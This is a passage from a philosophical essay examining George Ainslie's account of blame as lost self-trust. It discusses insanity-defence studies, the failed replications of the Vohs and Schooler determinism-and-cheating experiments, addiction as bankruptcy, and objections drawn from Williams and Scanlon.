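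Ainslie finds steadier intuitions in verdicts on insanity. American states have used very different legal tests, some based on whether a mental disease drove the defendant to act and others on whether she knew right from wrong. He cites a 1995 study by Carmen Cirincione and colleagues as showing that juries accept the defence at similar rates across states. Margaret McGreevy and colleagues reported in 1991 that changing California's test in 1982 had made no practical difference to the acquittal rate.

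Court statistics can't show that jurors ignored the law, because lawyers may advise different defendants to plead insanity when the test changes, and judges decide many of these cases without a jury. Norman Finkel avoided both problems in a controlled experiment in 1989, and found that different instructions about insanity made no significant difference to verdicts. Jurors seem to rely on a sense of responsibility that they bring to court. But the experiment doesn't show that they get it by imagining how they would blame themselves, since Strawson's natural reactions would produce the same stable verdicts.

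### Does believing in determinism make people behave worse?

Ainslie's claim that determinism is no excuse seemed to conflict with a well-known pair of experiments in *The Value of Believing in Free Will* (Vohs and Schooler, 2008). In the first, 30 students read one of two passages by the biologist Francis Crick. One passage said that free will is an illusion and the other didn't discuss it. The students then worked out 20 sums in their heads as they appeared on a computer. The experimenters told them that a fault would make each answer appear on the screen unless they pressed the space bar, and that nobody would know whether they had pressed it. Students who had read the passage against free will let the answer appear 14 times on average, compared with 9.7 times for the others.

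Doing nothing counted as cheating in that experiment, so the passage might only have made students passive. The second experiment had usable results from 119 of its 122 students. Some spent a minute thinking about each of 15 statements that supported determinism, while others read statements in favour of free will or neutral facts about topics such as sugar cane. They then answered 15 test questions, marked their own answers, shredded the sheets and took a dollar for each correct answer. In two further groups, the experimenter marked the answers, so students couldn't cheat. Students who had read the determinist statements and marked their own work took more money than the other groups.

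The experimenters knew only the total that each group of two to five students had taken, but the published analysis counted the group's average as a separate result for each member. In corrected statistics from Vohs and Schooler, the five conditions no longer differed significantly overall at the usual level (p = 0.068), though the determinism group still differed significantly from the rest (p = 0.01).

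Other researchers have had trouble repeating the results. Buttrick and colleagues (2020) repeated the first experiment with 621 people for *Many Labs 5*, a project that reruns disputed studies. Some participants received versions of the original materials, and others an easier text with a more reliable questionnaire. In *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?*, Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues (2020) ran five online studies. In two of them, participants read Crick's passages and then had a chance to overstate their test scores.

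The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals differ. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. A minus sign means that people who read the argument against free will cheated less.

| Experiment | Participants | Drop in belief in free will | Increase in cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vohs and Schooler, first | 30 | 1.20 | 0.88 |
| Vohs and Schooler, second | 119 | 1.46 | 0.84 |
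| *Many Labs 5* | 621 | No clear change | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Nadelhoffer and colleagues, second | 283 | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Nadelhoffer and colleagues, third | 268 | 0.17 (not significant) | −0.10 (not significant) |

Nadelhoffer and colleagues did shift people's beliefs with the 15 statements when they used much larger samples. Among 804 people, those who read the determinist statements rated their agreement with "I have free will" at 73 out of 100, and the others rated it at 83.

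The meta-analysis mentioned earlier, *Manipulating belief in free will and its downstream consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022), found that the experiments lowered belief in free will by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, but found no good evidence that they changed behaviour. The drop in belief was more than twice as large in published experiments (0.51) as in unpublished ones (0.23). Only eight of the experiments measured cheating, so a small effect on it remains possible. Jonathan Schooler, who had helped to run the original experiments, co-wrote the meta-analysis.

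Like Holton, Ainslie attributed the original results to a confusion of determinism with fatalism, which led participants to treat determinism as a sort of disease that everyone has. But the replications failed, so there is probably no effect for him to explain. The failures fit his view that bargaining with oneself continues to work whatever one believes about determinism, but they hardly test it, because most of the texts barely changed participants' beliefs. *Many Labs 5* comes a little closer to a test, since it found that participants who expressed less belief in free will were no more likely to cheat, whatever they had just read. A direct test would follow convinced determinists and convinced believers in free will as they tried to keep resolutions, and compare how guilty they felt and how much confidence they lost after a lapse.

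### Addiction as bankruptcy

People often excuse addicts on the grounds that addiction is a disease. In reply, Ainslie compares addiction to eczema, a skin disease in which the itching is involuntary but the scratching, which does the damage, is a choice. An addict may have inherited an unusually strong appetite for a drug, or acquired one by using it, and that appetite could count as a disease. But it affects her behaviour by tempting her, and some addicts stop using a drug in return for quite small payments.

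An addict whom Ainslie would call bankrupt might have broken so many promises to herself that she expects to abstain only 10 per cent of the time in future if she resists tonight, and 5 per cent if she doesn't. In the numerical example, her self-trust gives her just 1.1 units of incentive to resist a temptation worth 15, though other incentives can still influence her.

With these figures, a payment worth 14 units would make the addict abstain, and one worth 13 would not. Another addict might need 5 units, and a third might need 50. All three weigh their options in the same way, and no particular sum separates choice from compulsion. Ainslie and Monterosso describe a continuum from the urge to panic down to a casual wish for another dessert. They think that even panic is ultimately a choice, because people can learn not to give in to it, as some learn to control the distress of childbirth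 or dental drilling. But this is so hard to learn that the law has to excuse people who fail. If they are right, we can't decide whether to blame someone just by showing that she made a choice.

Courts still have to decide whom to hold responsible. Ainslie and Monterosso suggest holding a person responsible to the extent that the prospect of being held responsible could realistically have affected her choice. This test is very close to the deterrence theory that Ainslie rejects as an account of what blame is. It also differs from ordinary opinion. Monterosso and colleagues found that people's judgements depended only slightly on whether punishment could deter the behaviour.

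Ainslie and Monterosso think the law could treat a hopeless addict much as it treats a bankrupt debtor. Bankruptcy is a practical model because a court can declare it without deciding whether the debtor has a disease. The court accepts that pressing her further is pointless, and usually imposes restrictions to protect other people. But nobody can inspect an addict's credibility with herself as a court can inspect a debtor's accounts. She may also recover that credibility overnight by seeing her habit differently, as Premack's smoker did, whereas a bankrupt company can't raise money by reinterpreting its accounts. Ainslie also warns that forgiving everything people do because of an addiction would create "moral hazard", the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear the consequences.

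If guilt is a loss of confidence, the comparison implies that the addict with 1.1 units left can't feel much of it. She should feel worst after her early relapses and less guilty after each later one. Some addicts do become indifferent, but others remain deeply ashamed after years of failure. Perhaps each relapse also damages their trust in themselves as parents or friends. Researchers could test Ainslie's account by asking addicts how likely they think they are to abstain and then, if they relapse, how guilty they feel. If he is right, those who expected to fail should feel less guilty.

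### From losing trust to deserving blame

Ainslie asks why we should hesitate to blame other people for things we would blame ourselves for. He concludes that determinism doesn't threaten the legitimacy of social blame, because it doesn't affect the self-blame on which he thinks social blame is modelled.

This conclusion goes further than Ainslie's argument allows. He has explained why a lapse harms the person who lapses, whether or not earlier causes fixed it. Heavy drinking also leads to a hangover whether or not earlier causes fixed the drinking, but that doesn't show that the drinker deserves the hangover. Saying that a wrongdoer deserves blame means that she ought to suffer it because of what she did, or at least that she couldn't reasonably complain about it. A determinist can accept everything Ainslie says about lost confidence and still answer that the dieter should expect less of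 herself but doesn't deserve to feel bad about the cake. Galen Strawson and Pereboom could say the same of a murderer.

Explaining why people hold a belief doesn't automatically discredit it either. *When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”* describes a view, defended by the philosopher Shaun Nichols, that an explanation undermines a belief if it traces the belief to an unreliable process such as wishful thinking. So it matters how reliable empathy is as a guide to blame. Ainslie says that people misjudge others whose experience differs from their own, and sees trial by a jury of peers as one attempt to correct for this. More importantly, imagining oneself in another person's place can at best show what one would feel there, not that the feeling would be deserved.

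Some wrongdoers have no future conduct to worry about. Imagine a dying man who tells his brother a cruel lie to settle an old score. He will be dead by morning, so the lie can't lower anyone's expectations of how he will behave. Yet his brother may blame him for years, and he may spend his last night feeling guilty. Ainslie could attribute both feelings to habits formed in situations where trust was useful. That might explain them, but it would also mean that the brothers are reacting to a loss that hasn't occurred. Most people would say that the dying man is as much to blame as someone who told the same lie with decades left to live.

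Other wrongdoers still trust themselves because they have kept to their own rules. A disciplined burglar who never drinks before a job and never carries a weapon may trust himself more after every successful theft. Someone with no conscience may not feel guilty about anything. Ainslie mentions sociopaths only as people who shouldn't judge others, since they aren't moved by others' motives. But he also says that social blame is legitimate only to the extent that another person's self-control resembles our own. By that standard, we would have the least right to blame the people who care least about the harm they do. An observer who imagines being such a person but keeps her own conscience blames him for guilt he doesn't feel, while one who imagines having no conscience finds nothing to blame.

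People also blame themselves for things they couldn't control. Ainslie's example is a student who fails an exam that was too hard for her. If she thinks the failure was her fault, she can go on believing that she is clever enough to pass. Blaming herself to keep her confidence is psychologically plausible, but it reverses Ainslie's main account, in which the dieter's self-blame consists in losing confidence.

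In 1976 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel terrible in a way that a bystander won't. Other people will try to console him, though they might think less of him if he were too easily consoled. Anyone in his place would probably reproach themselves, so Ainslie's formula implies that other people should blame him. They don't, because they distinguish what they would feel in his place from what he did. They must be using some standard of fault that doesn't come from empathy.

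Ainslie's account holds up best where it concerns trust. T. M. Scanlon argued in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that blaming someone means judging that her attitudes have damaged her relationships with others, and changing one's own attitude to her accordingly. This kind of blame doesn't require her to have had more than one possible future. If the treasurer of a club steals from it, the members can take the accounts away from her and decide what she would have to do to get them back without first settling whether determinism is true.

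But the members would also take the accounts away from an honest treasurer who kept losing money because of a brain tumour. They would resent only the thief, and most of them would think she deserved it. Ainslie can explain the difference by saying that they would blame themselves if they had stolen, but not if they had fallen ill. He would still need to show that their resentment is justified, and the loss of trust can't justify it, because they have lost trust in both treasurers.
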